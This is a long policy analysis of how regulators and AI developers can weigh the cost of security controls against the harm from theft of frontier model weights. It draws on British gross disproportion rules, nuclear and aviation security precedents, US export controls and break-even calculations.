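Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a society can make the wrong choice if it assesses catastrophes one at a time. In their simplest example, each of two future catastrophes would halve consumption. Society would give up 40% of its consumption to avert either one, but only 60% to avert both, because people who have already given up 40% find further cuts more painful. If averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, each project passes a cost-benefit test when assessed alone, but society should avert only one.

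Averting one disaster is also worth more when a second one threatens. Society would pay 40% to avert one of the disasters when both threaten, but 33% if it were the only threat, because a further fall in consumption hurts people more when they already expect to be poorer.

Martin and Pindyck then apply their method to seven real dangers, using rough figures for probability, damage and cost. Each is worth averting when considered alone. With a risk aversion of 2, society should avert all but climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With a risk aversion of 4, it should avert climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

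A $100 million control on model weights is too small to change what a dollar is worth to society, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for it if there are not too many such projects. But the same $80 quadrillion loss could also be used to justify the budgets of nuclear command systems, asteroid surveys and laboratories that handle viruses. Each might pass a cost-benefit test alone, even if society could not afford all of them together. A regulator who accepts an extinction risk as a reason for one control should check what else the same reasoning would require.

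### Practical ways to treat the tail

In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) finds no universal rule for when to use cost-benefit analysis on risks dominated by catastrophic outcomes. Analysts can still use it in ways that limit the damage from a bad guess.

The simplest way to handle a catastrophic outcome that dominates the sum is to cap the loss, for example at the total wealth of everyone affected. A cap keeps the sum finite and prevents the analyst from demanding more than people have. But it undervalues small risks. Someone with $500,000 could reasonably pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, but a $500,000 cap on the loss would value that protection at $5. It is better to cap the total people have to pay and leave the price of small risks uncapped.

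Another option is to report the tail on a separate line. The analyst values computer crime and smaller attacks in the usual way, then states how much the security control would change the chance of a disaster that kills, say, more than a billion people. Readers can then see how much of the case depends on that number. However, a developer may treat a harm with no money value assigned to it as if its value were zero.

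Nordhaus suggests repeating the analysis with rarer and rarer events to see whether the decision changes, which makes separate reporting more useful. Each line on the list adds $10 million to the expected loss from a theft. With a factor of 10, each line therefore raises the spending limit by $4 million a year for the control that cuts the yearly chance of theft by four percentage points. If that control costs $5 million, it passes once the analyst counts the second line, the 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion loss, and adding rarer disasters cannot reverse that. If it costs $30 million, it passes only if the analyst counts the eighth line, a one-in-a-billion chance of a $10 quadrillion loss. The case for spending $5 million is much stronger because it doesn't depend on estimates for the rarest disasters.

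The analyst can also value catastrophic outcomes at what a government ordinarily pays to protect its own citizens. Shulman and Thornley argue for this approach in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They consider a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the low end of the official American range at the time, and with heavy discounting, the benefit is $646 billion, which exceeds the cost even though it counts only American lives.

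Shulman and Thornley reject a stronger argument, that losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. A government that accepted it would have to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. They would instead let governments add whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. If each American would pay $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.

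At the low value per life, a control that cuts the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $2.3 billion a year to the United States, instead of $80 billion. At the Health and Safety Executive's value for a workplace death, it is worth about £156 million a year to Britain. Governments already use these values per life for roads and factories, so a developer who disputes them has to explain why AI should be held to a lower safety standard.

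This approach still needs a probability. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine 1,000 possible worlds and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one, which is an appeal to intuition. Because the approach counts only citizens, its result is a minimum and is best reported on a separate line next to the worldwide figure.

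### Counting the aversion to large losses twice

HSE's disproportion factor already allows for how many people could die at once. An analyst who also adds a premium to the benefit for this reason counts the aversion to mass deaths twice.

Suppose a control averts £10 million of expected harm a year. With a factor of 10, the developer must spend up to £100 million a year on it. An analyst who multiplies the harm by five because of its scale, then uses a factor of 2, gets the same limit. Multiplying the harm by five and also using the factor of 10 raises the limit to £500 million.

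A disaster that would kill 8 billion people should be counted in the benefit as 8 billion deaths multiplied by its probability, and the factor then applies as usual. Counting every death in this way is not itself a premium. It is also legitimate to put a higher price on an especially bad death. Shulman and Thornley suggest doing so for deaths from nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic, by analogy with the higher values that officials have recommended for cancer. This higher price reflects how people would die rather than how many would die together, so it does not overlap with the factor.

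The overlap is harder to notice when the benefit comes from an economic model, because the model's risk aversion already gives extra weight to large losses. When Martin and Pindyck raise risk aversion from 2 to 4, the share of consumption that society would give up to avert a climate catastrophe rises from 4.8% to 18%. For bioterrorism, which in their figures is more frequent but less damaging, it rises only from 4.7% to 7.9%. A benefit from a model like this should be paired with a factor near the low end of HSE's range.

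Analysts can also count caution about uncertainty twice. HSE allows an extra margin for uncertain inputs only if the analyst has not already used extreme values for those inputs. An analyst who uses the highest expert estimate of the chance of extinction should not also choose a high factor to allow for uncertainty about that chance.

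## Treating theft as a national-security matter instead of pricing it

Governments protect many things, such as war plans, without calculating their money value. Officials could treat frontier model weights the same way and decide how well developers must guard them. They would then not need to estimate $H$, the expected harm from one theft, or the chance of extinction.

### Adequate protection

The Atomic Energy Act allows the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to license a nuclear power plant only if the plant gives the public "adequate protection". In *Union of Concerned Scientists v NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the NRC must decide what is adequate without considering cost. The court added that adequate protection need not mean zero risk. Two years later, the court let the NRC judge adequacy case by case, without a general definition.

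The NRC does consider cost when a new requirement goes beyond adequate protection. Under its backfit rule, revised in 1988 after the court's decision, the NRC must show that imposing such a requirement on an existing plant would substantially increase safety or security and that the increase justifies the cost. This test is closer to ordinary cost-benefit analysis than to gross disproportion, so the NRC may demand less than HSE would in these cases.

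For a safety improvement, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can estimate how much radiation exposure it would prevent and multiply that by a price derived from the value of a statistical life. It can't do this for most security measures because nobody knows how often attacks will occur. When the NRC tightened security at power reactors in 2009, it described the benefits in words, even where the rules required it to weigh costs, and concluded that those benefits justified the costs of the new requirements.

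The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides what counts as adequate security by describing the attackers that a nuclear plant's guards must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons and skills. It calls this description the design basis threat and keeps the details secret. RAND's security levels for model weights are also defined by the attackers each level should be able to stop.

A 1967 regulation excuses nuclear plant owners from protecting against attacks by an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or someone else. When the NRC revised the design basis threat in 2007, it left out attacks from the air because it considered other parts of the government responsible for stopping them.

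A similar rule for AI would wrongly excuse developers from reaching SL4 and SL5, the levels meant to defend against government-backed attackers. An air force can protect a reactor without the owner's help, but the government can't protect weights without the developer's, because a foreign intelligence service can copy them over a network that only the developer can redesign. The government could share intelligence and help pay for the work, but the developer would have to do most of it.

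### Grading by damage

The US government classifies secrets by how much harm their disclosure would do. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, information is Confidential if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "damage" to national security, Secret if it could cause "serious damage" and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage". The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the damage, but does not have to estimate its monetary value.

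The grade then determines the protection, without anyone weighing a particular document's value against the cost of guarding it. Federal rules allow Secret documents to be kept in an approved safe. A safe holding Top Secret documents needs an additional safeguard, such as an inspection every two hours or an alarm that brings guards within 15 minutes.

Officials could grade models in the same way, by what a thief could do with them. A model that helps amateurs commit fraud might get a low grade, and one that could do the work of a weapons laboratory might get the highest. The developer would have to provide the security required for its model's grade.

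Grades such as "serious damage" and "exceptionally grave damage" rank harms but don't measure how far apart they are. Exceptionally grave damage might be twice as bad as serious damage or a thousand times as bad, so an analyst cannot put a grade into the formula for $B$, the money value of the harm averted. Someone must still decide how much security to require for each grade, and that decision involves cost even if nobody writes the cost down.

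Officials also tend to classify documents too high, because they may be blamed for a leak if they classify too low but rarely suffer for the opposite mistake. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified. To counter this, the 2009 order requires officials to choose the lower level when in doubt. An AI developer has an incentive to grade too low, because it pays for its own security and loses sales if the controls slow it down. A regulator should therefore not leave the grading to the developer, and should probably choose the higher grade when in doubt.

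### What Executive Order 12866 exempts

Officials can also avoid pricing a harm by exempting the rule that addresses it from economic review. Executive Order 12866, signed in 1993, requires US agencies to send significant rules to the White House for review. For the most expensive rules, agencies must also assess costs and benefits and quantify them as far as feasible.

The order has no general exemption for national security. It exempts rules that pertain to a "military or foreign affairs function of the United States", except rules on procurement or on importing or exporting non-defence goods and services. A rule on exporting a commercial AI model would therefore normally need review. The White House office that runs the reviews can exempt other categories of rule. A January 2025 order on deregulation, Executive Order 14192, explicitly exempts national-security rules, but only from its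 own requirement to repeal ten rules for each new one.

Agencies have analysed the costs and benefits of other security rules. The Government Accountability Office reports that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, did so for its rule on foreign technology in connected vehicles. It also reports that the Justice Department prepared a regulatory impact analysis for its rule on keeping sensitive personal data away from hostile countries.

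In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI diffusion rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of some model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the control on weights covered closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and BIS would refuse export licences for them by default. Licensing does not stop theft, but the rule was meant to prevent some of the same harm as security against theft, since both keep powerful models from hostile governments.

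The Federal Register (2025) lists the rule as significant under the 1993 order, which suggests that the government did not treat it as exempt. Even so, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the controls qualitatively. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites assessments by intelligence and homeland-security officials that AI could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, mount powerful cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance. BIS also said that the same models could improve access to healthcare, education and food. It then "determined" that the controls were necessary for national security and foreign policy. The export-control statute exempts such controls from most court review, so a developer would have had little chance of getting a judge to examine that conclusion.

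Critics thought BIS had misjudged the costs. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) objected that the rule put complex limits on chip exports to about 150 "middle-tier" countries. It predicted that the rule would reduce demand for American chips and encourage other countries to build computing industries without them, weakening the American lead the rule was meant to protect.

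In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department under the new administration said it would not enforce the rule, calling the policies behind it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". A year later the department had not formally rescinded the rule, though people often describe it as withdrawn. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect. BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House in February 2026 and withdrew that replacement the next month, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

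The same department called the controls necessary in January and counterproductive in May. An outsider cannot tell whether the two administrations disagreed about how likely the harm was, how bad it would be or how much business the controls would cost. If both had published even rough estimates, readers could at least have seen which ones differed.

### How Google DeepMind weighs theft against innovation

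Companies also set security levels without pricing the harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a level for each of several dangerous capabilities and gives reasons. This account uses version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026 and still the newest on the company's list that July. The framework's levels follow RAND's, except that it adds a level 2+, which is SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

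| What the model can do | Recommended level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with limited resources carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | 2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Greatly assist high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | Defenders can adapt after a theft |
| Substantially speed up AI development | 3 | A theft could have lasting effects, but the model is only part of the system |
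| Do all the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost | 4 | A thief could quickly build far more powerful models |

DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal the cyberattack model, but concludes that higher security and "the resulting costs to innovation" are "likely not warranted", because automated defences and changes in behaviour would limit the damage. It recommends exceptional security for the model that replaces research teams, even though this may have "substantial innovation costs".

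These two judgments imply something about money. Suppose that moving from level 2+ to level 4 would cost $K$ a year, including the cost of slower research, and would cut the yearly chance of theft by $\Delta p$. If DeepMind weighs harm and cost equally, it must think that

$$H_{\text{cyber}} < \frac{K}{\Delta p} < H_{\text{research}},$$

where the two values of $H$ are the expected harm from stealing each model. With an invented cost of $500 million and a cut from 5% to 1%, the dividing line is $12.5 billion per theft. DeepMind would in effect be judging that stealing the cyberattack model does less harm than that, and that stealing the research model does more. This assumes that the extra security is equally effective for both models, although the research model would probably attract more capable thieves.

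The framework says that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". This sounds like weighing costs and benefits equally, but the gross disproportion test is stricter. With a disproportion factor of 10, DeepMind could refuse level 4 for the cyberattack model only if a theft would do less than $1.25 billion of harm. The earlier estimate for a model like Mythos Preview was $2.8 billion to $4.6 billion, based on invented probabilities that the stolen copy becomes public. If that estimate is about right, DeepMind's refusal passes an ordinary cost-benefit test but fails the gross disproportion test.

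DeepMind's reason for the first row of the table is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the thief will also be the one to misuse the weights. A government could steal a model that helps people make biological weapons and later lose control of its copy. The low skill of the people the model helps most would then be no protection.

The recommendations also leave DeepMind considerable discretion. It can accept a lower level if its security matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if it decides that publishing the weights would do more good than harm. It recommends level 4 on the basis that the whole field must adopt it, but if each company waits for the rest, none will reach that level.

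Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 companies against practices from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. They point out that a company that states no limit still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can hardly check that limit. They assessed earlier versions of the policies. Frontier Risk analyzes DeepMind's 2026 version in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and welcomes the stricter level 2+, but finds that it still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

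### Reasons to leave out the price

The best information about theft may be secret. An intelligence agency might know that a foreign government has recruited someone inside a particular AI developer. The agency could tell the developer to improve its security but could not publish the evidence, so a valuation based only on public information would greatly underestimate the chance of theft.

Attackers also adapt, and unlike faulty equipment, they might read a developer's safety report. If the developer publishes a calculation showing that controls on bribery are not worth their cost, attackers learn that bribing its staff may work.

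Adaptive attackers can also make each control look useless when an analyst values it alone. Suppose a thief can get in through a supplier or through an employee, and either route gives a 5% chance of success. If the developer secures only one route, the thief uses the other and the chance stays at 5%. Securing both cuts it to 1%. An analyst who assesses the two controls separately would reject both, even if they are well worth buying together. A security level avoids this mistake because it requires a set of controls at once.

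These are good reasons to keep some calculations secret and to value controls in groups, but they don't show that calculation is impossible. A cleared official can use secret evidence in a valuation, and an analyst can calculate the benefit of a whole security level as easily as that of a single control.

The last argument, that protecting model weights is part of defence and ministers should set the level, is harder to answer. If a theft weakens a country's military position, the whole country bears the loss, and no individual has ever paid for a share of that position. Elected governments already decide how much to spend on armed forces without asking what each voter would pay, and voters can remove them if they decide badly. The argument is strong for losses such as a shorter lead, but weak for fraud and ransomware, where the victims are individuals and companies whose losses researchers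 can count.

### Reasons to keep it

Once officials call a harm a matter of national security, they have no obvious point at which to stop requiring more protection. They can tell a developer at SL3 to reach SL4, and one at SL4 to reach SL5. Even at SL5, another guard or inspection would reduce the risk slightly. The NRC avoids this by declaring some level of protection adequate, but choosing that level is still a judgment about how much protection is worth having.

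Cost can also enter such judgments without anyone admitting it. In *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), GAO examined how the NRC had revised the design basis threat after 11 September. The nuclear industry had objected to parts of the NRC staff's proposals, including some of the weapons that guards would have to face, and the staff then changed some of the proposals. NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of intelligence, but GAO found that the changes appeared to reflect what the industry considered feasible to defend against rather than what terrorists might do. The design basis threat is secret, so the public could not judge which account was right.

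The decision can also harm people who had no part in it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's licence requirement led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, customers in allied countries, including some governments, got no notice and had no remedy under their contracts. They argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, so the requirement may have weakened those countries' defences. A cost-benefit analysis that counted effects on people worldwide would have had to list that loss.

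American aviation security shows how much the missing numbers can matter. In *A Risk and Cost-Benefit Assessment of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008), the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller compared hardened cockpit doors with air marshals, armed officers who travel on some flights. They assumed that, without the security measures, an attack like 11 September would kill about 3,000 people every ten years, or 300 a year.

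| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of the risk removed | Lives saved per year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened cockpit doors | $40 million | 16.67% | 50 | $800,000 |
| Air marshals | $900 million | 1.67% | 5 | $180 million |

The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $5.8 million in 2008. At that value, the doors cost about a seventh of what they were worth, and the marshals cost 31 times what they were worth. Under a gross disproportion test with a factor of 10, the operator would have to install the doors but could refuse the marshals. An official who asked only whether each measure improved national security would have approved both.

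Stewart and Mueller's figures count only deaths, and the shares of risk removed are largely their own judgment. Marshals may also deter attacks that nobody hears about. If such an attack would otherwise happen every three years instead of every ten, the marshals would cost $54 million per life saved. That is just under ten times the value of a life, so the test would require them. The comparison between the two measures is more reliable, because the doors save a life for 1/225 of what the marshals cost however often attacks would happen.

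A regulator who refuses to price weight theft can use the same kind of comparison. If one control costs $10 million and cuts the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points, and another costs $200 million and cuts it by one, the developer should start with the first. This ranking does not require a value for $H$, but it also does not show whether the developer should go on to buy the second control.

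### When the benefit is beyond price

Under the gross disproportion test, a developer can refuse a control only if $C/B$, the ratio of cost to benefit, exceeds the disproportion factor. If officials declare that the harm from a theft is beyond any price, $B$ is in effect infinite for every control that reduces the chance of theft, and $C/B$ is zero whatever the control costs. The developer then could not refuse a control that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 4.99%, whether it costs £1 billion or £100 billion.

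The most reliable way to prevent the theft of a model is to delete every copy, and the test would require this because deletion also has a finite cost. Officials would presumably object that deleting the country's best model would damage national security too, since a rival would take the lead. That would put the cost beyond price as well, and dividing one infinite amount by another gives no answer. Less drastic controls have the same problem, because cutting systems off from outside networks, for example, can slow research and so shorten the lead it is meant to protect.

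In practice, officials refuse some measures. When they do, they are either treating the harm as finite, in which case they could say roughly how large they think it is, or applying another test, such as what the industry can afford. A regulator that calls the benefit priceless but claims to apply the gross disproportion test is doing one of these without admitting it.

British safety law and the NRC both combine a fixed standard with a cost test. HSE does not let a company use cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk, so some protection is compulsory whatever it costs. A regulator could likewise make SL3 the minimum for every frontier developer on national-security grounds, without putting a price on theft. It could then use the gross disproportion test to decide which measures between SL3 and SL4 a developer must also take, and for those it would need a finite value for $B$.

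## Working back from the cost to a break-even value

A regulator who needs a finite value for the harm from a theft can start from the cost of a security control instead of estimating the harm first. The regulator then works out how harmful a theft would have to be before the developer had to pay for the control. Economists call this break-even analysis. It is often easier to judge whether the harm exceeds a given sum than to estimate the harm itself.

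Write $C$ for the yearly cost of the control, $\Delta p$ for the fall in the yearly chance of theft, $H$ for the expected harm per theft and $D$ for the disproportion factor. The yearly benefit is $\Delta p \times H$, and the developer may refuse only if the cost is more than $D$ times that. Rearranged, the developer may refuse only if

$$H < \frac{C}{D \times \Delta p}.$$

The right-hand side is the break-even value. It rises with the cost of the control and falls as the control becomes more effective. If the control also saves the developer money, the saving is first subtracted from $C$. The $12.5 billion dividing line in the discussion of Google DeepMind's framework was a break-even value with a factor of 1.

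Under British law, the burden of proof stays with the developer rather than the regulator, so the developer has to show that a theft would do less harm than the break-even value.

### Cockpit barriers and incident reports

American agencies use break-even analysis when they know what a rule will cost but not what it will prevent. For example, in 2018 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require new airliners to have a second barrier that the crew closes before opening the cockpit door. Pilots have to open the door on long flights to use the lavatory or collect a meal, and a hijacker could rush in. According to the FAA's final rule (Federal Register, 2023), each barrier costs about $35,000 to buy and install. With training and other costs, the total over about 50 years is $236.5 million in present value, or $20.3 million a year, at a discount rate of 7%.

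The FAA did not trust any estimate of how many attacks the barriers would stop. There had been only one attack like 11 September, and researchers disagreed about how well the other layers of security worked. Stewart and Mueller thought airport screening would disrupt 15% of such attacks, while another pair of researchers put it at 50%.

The FAA therefore fixed the harm and solved for the probability. It valued New York's losses in 2001 at $38.9 billion in property and earnings, plus $32.6 billion for 2,763 deaths at $11.8 million each. It halved the total to $35.7 billion to represent an attack with one aircraft. Dividing $236.5 million by $35.7 billion gave 0.66%, the yearly chance of an attack at which the FAA said the rule would break even.

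One commenter objected that the FAA had divided 50 years of costs, $236.5 million, by the harm from a single attack, which does not give a yearly chance. The commenter was right. With the yearly cost of $20.3 million, the break-even chance is 0.057% a year, or one attack in about 1,760 years instead of one in 151. The FAA rejected the correction, although in the same document it corrected someone else for treating the $236.5 million as a yearly cost. The mistake made the break-even chance almost 12 times too high, so the barriers looked harder to justify than they were.

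Both percentages assume that a barrier stops every attack. If it stopped half of them, the break-even chance would double.

An analyst can work back in the same way from the cost of a rule about computer crime. In April 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, proposed requiring about 316,000 organisations in critical industries to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA (2024) estimated that the rule would cost industry $148.8 million a year. With the government's costs, the total is $244.6 million a year, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA proposes cyber incident reporting rules under CIRCIA to strengthen US cybersecurity*. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the final rule was still awaiting White House review in November 2026.

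Reporting an attack may help the agency warn the next victim, though it does not stop the attack itself. Victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, so the rule would pay for itself if the warnings prevented 1.5% of losses on that scale. The gross disproportion test counts only the cost to the organisations under the duty, and with a factor of 10 it lowers the break-even share to 0.09%. Both shares are somewhat too low because many of the reported losses are from frauds against individuals, which the rule would not affect.

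Any error in the cost estimate also carries over to the break-even value. CISA's main estimate of industry's costs over the whole period was $1.4 billion, within a range of $1.2 billion to $3.2 billion. About $1.1 billion of the main estimate is for time spent reading the rule and related material, including $432 million for organisations to find out that the rule does not apply to them. If the highest estimate is right, industry's break-even share more than doubles.

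### A billion-dollar control

For model weights, the more useful unknown to solve for is the harm. Suppose a control costs $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 3%. With a disproportion factor of 10, the break-even value is

$$\frac{\$1 \text{ billion}}{10 \times 0.02} = \$5 \text{ billion per theft}.$$

Suppose also that a stolen copy stays useful for half a year, and that one stolen copy in five becomes public straight away. These inputs are all invented. The misuse figures are not: they come from Anterola and colleagues, whose central estimate implies that publishing the weights of a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of computer crime a year if the public could already use the model online. The expected misuse per theft is then

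$$0.2 \times 0.5 \times \$67.9 \text{ billion} = \$6.79 \text{ billion}.$$

This is above the break-even value, so the developer must buy the control. Equivalently, the control averts about $136 million of misuse a year and costs 7.4 times that, which is within the factor of 10.

The result is much less reliable than it looks. Anterola and colleagues scale their figures to the worldwide cost of computer crime without AI, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The $67.9 billion also includes phishing, fraud and other simple crimes that people could commit with models they can already download. Without those crimes, the figure falls to $18 billion.

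| Misuse estimate | Added by publication, per year | Expected misuse per theft | Averted by the control, per year | Cost divided by benefit | Verdict on misuse alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low baseline ($100 billion) | $13.6 billion | $1.36 billion | $27 million | 37 | May refuse |
| Central baseline, without simple crimes | $18 billion | $1.8 billion | $36 million | 28 | May refuse |
| Central baseline ($500 billion) | $67.9 billion | $6.79 billion | $136 million | 7.4 | Required |
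| High baseline ($1 trillion) | $135.8 billion | $13.58 billion | $272 million | 3.7 | Required |

The second row is probably the fairest for a theft in late 2026. The simple crimes alone come to $4.99 billion per theft, almost exactly the break-even value, but criminals would commit most of them without the theft.

Even if one accepts the $67.9 billion, the margin is small. The inputs are multiplied together, so lowering any one of them by about a quarter would reverse the conclusion. The developer could refuse the control if computer crime costs less than $368 billion a year, if a stolen copy stays useful for less than 4.4 months, if fewer than 14.7% of stolen copies become public, or if the control cuts the yearly chance of theft by less than 1.5 percentage points rather than the assumed two.

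At the low baseline, the yearly chance of theft is only 5%, but the control would have to cut it by 7.4 percentage points to be worth requiring. Preventing misuse therefore could not by itself justify spending $1 billion a year, even on a control that made theft impossible.

### What the lost lead would have to be worth

Misuse is only one of the harms, and the calculation so far gives no value to the four thefts in five after which the thief keeps the copy private. If many of those thieves are governments, the main harm is a shorter lead. In the low case, misuse supplies $1.36 billion of the $5 billion, so the lost lead has to supply the other $3.64 billion. Spread over 80% of thefts, that is

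$$\frac{\$5 \text{ billion} - \$1.36 \text{ billion}}{0.8} \approx \$4.6 \text{ billion}.$$

If losing the lead does at least that much harm in each of those cases, the developer must buy the control after all. In the second row of the table, the figure is $4 billion. If publication also shortens the lead, as it probably would, every theft causes this loss, so both figures are slightly too high. In the low case, a loss of $3.64 billion per theft would then be enough to require the control.

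The break-even value can be converted into time using the earlier prices for a month of lead, which also rest on invented inputs. At the replacement cost of $2 billion a month, a theft would have to set the leader back by about 2.3 months to reach that value. At the $20 billion a month derived from the risk of catastrophe, a week would be enough.

A developer and a regulator might find this easier to argue about than the value of a lead in general. The developer has to claim that a private theft by a rival government does less than $4.6 billion of damage. It could argue that the government lacks the chips to use the copy, or that distillation would soon have closed the same gap. The regulator can test both claims against evidence about that government. This reasoning uses the wider version of the test, not the one in British law.

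### How far over the limit is enough

In two rows of the table the cost is more than ten times the benefit, but that alone does not justify the developer in rejecting the measure. HSE notes that duty-holders often have limited information about how often an accident would happen or how many people it would kill. It expects them to test whether the result changes when they vary their assumptions, particularly when they use the analysis to argue against a measure.

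The HSE rule on inputs that could be wrong by a factor of 3 applies here, so with a disproportion factor of 10, the cost must be more than 30 times the benefit before the refusal becomes compelling. The ratio in the second row is 28, just short of that.

The low baseline gives a ratio of 37, which is above 30, but a margin of a factor of 3 is too small here because the developer has picked the bottom of a range whose top is ten times higher. To cover the whole range, the ratio would have to be above 100. HSE also asks duty-holders to show that their inputs are conservative, which in a safety case means that they do not understate the harm, and the low baseline is the least conservative figure available.

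If the developer uses the low baseline and leaves out the simple crimes, the ratio rises to 139. That would pass even the stricter limit, at least for misuse. The developer would still have to defend the figures of half a year and one copy in five, and argue that losing a lead costs less than $5.8 billion.

The margin protects only against wrongly refusing a control. At the central baseline, where the ratio is 7.4, the developer cannot ask for a similar allowance on the grounds that the harm might be a third of the estimate.

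### Mistakes a reviewer should look for

Several common mistakes in break-even analysis produce answers that look plausible. The table shows how each mistake would affect the central case, where the correct ratio of cost to benefit is 7.4.

| Mistake | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|
| Counting all misuse after publication, instead of what publication adds | 3.7 |
| Counting a full year of harm from a copy that is useful for half a year | 3.7 |
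| Treating every stolen copy as if it became public | 1.5 |
| Assuming that the control removes the whole 5% chance of theft | 2.9 |
| Reading the fall from 5% to 3% as 40%, instead of two percentage points | 0.4 |
| Setting five years of costs against one year of benefits | 37 |

The first five mistakes make the control look better than it is. The last is the FAA's mistake, and here it would let the developer refuse a control that the test requires. A reviewer can catch most of these by writing the unit beside every number. The cost is in dollars per year and the fall in probability is in thefts per year, so the harm must be in dollars per theft. A figure in dollars per year, such as the $67.9 billion, cannot serve as $H$ until someone multiplies it by the time the copy stays useful and by the chance of publication.

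Checking units won't reveal an item that an analyst has counted twice or put in the wrong place. A reviewer should check that a later leak from a government's copy is counted under either misuse or proliferation, but not both, that the developer's own avoided losses are subtracted from the cost, not added to the benefit, and that the disproportion factor is applied only once. If an analyst has already divided by 10 to get the break-even value, applying the factor again would wrongly require the developer to pay to prevent a theft whose harm is only a tenth of that value.

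The analysis can also omit benefits. HSE wants duty-holders to count every risk that a measure reduces, including risks it was not designed for. A control that keeps thieves away from the weights may also protect algorithmic insights or unreleased models. A developer can make almost any company-wide control look too expensive by limiting the analysis to one model.

The break-even value rises in proportion to the cost, so the cost needs as much scrutiny as the harm. HSE accepts only costs that are necessary for the measure and fall on the duty-holder, and it rules out "gold plating or deluxe measures". If a developer doubles the cost by pricing a new data centre when a locked-down section of an existing one would do, a theft must do twice as much harm before the control is required.

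HSE distinguishes production that a company loses from production that it only postpones. An operator can sell oil later if it stays in the ground during safety work, so it may count little more than interest on the delay. A developer whose security work holds up a release for a month loses some sales permanently, because its model ages and competitors catch up in the meantime. It can count the profit on those lost sales. But if the developer could have done the work during a planned gap between training runs, HSE would expect it to show that rescheduling would not change the answer.

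### Comparing the break-even with legal thresholds

Some figures in laws and company policies can help readers judge whether a break-even value of $5 billion per theft is large.

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Anterola and colleagues give the same thresholds for New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The bill New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, used 100 deaths or serious injuries and the same $1 billion.

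OpenAI uses a far higher threshold. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

The break-even value is an average over everything that might follow a theft, so comparing these figures with it means multiplying each by its probability. A theft that was certain to cause one $1 billion incident, and nothing else, would fall well short of $5 billion. Reaching that value would take an average of five such incidents per theft. If OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, a 2.5% chance of that much damage comes to $5 billion. A developer that thought a theft had more than a 2.5% chance of leading to severe harm, by OpenAI's definition, would therefore have to buy the control.

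It is tempting to go further and read a price of life out of SB 53. If 50 deaths and $1 billion of damage are equally serious, each death is worth

$$\frac{\$1 \text{ billion}}{50} = \$20 \text{ million},$$

about 40% more than the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million. An analyst might quote this as the value that California's legislature puts on a life lost to AI.

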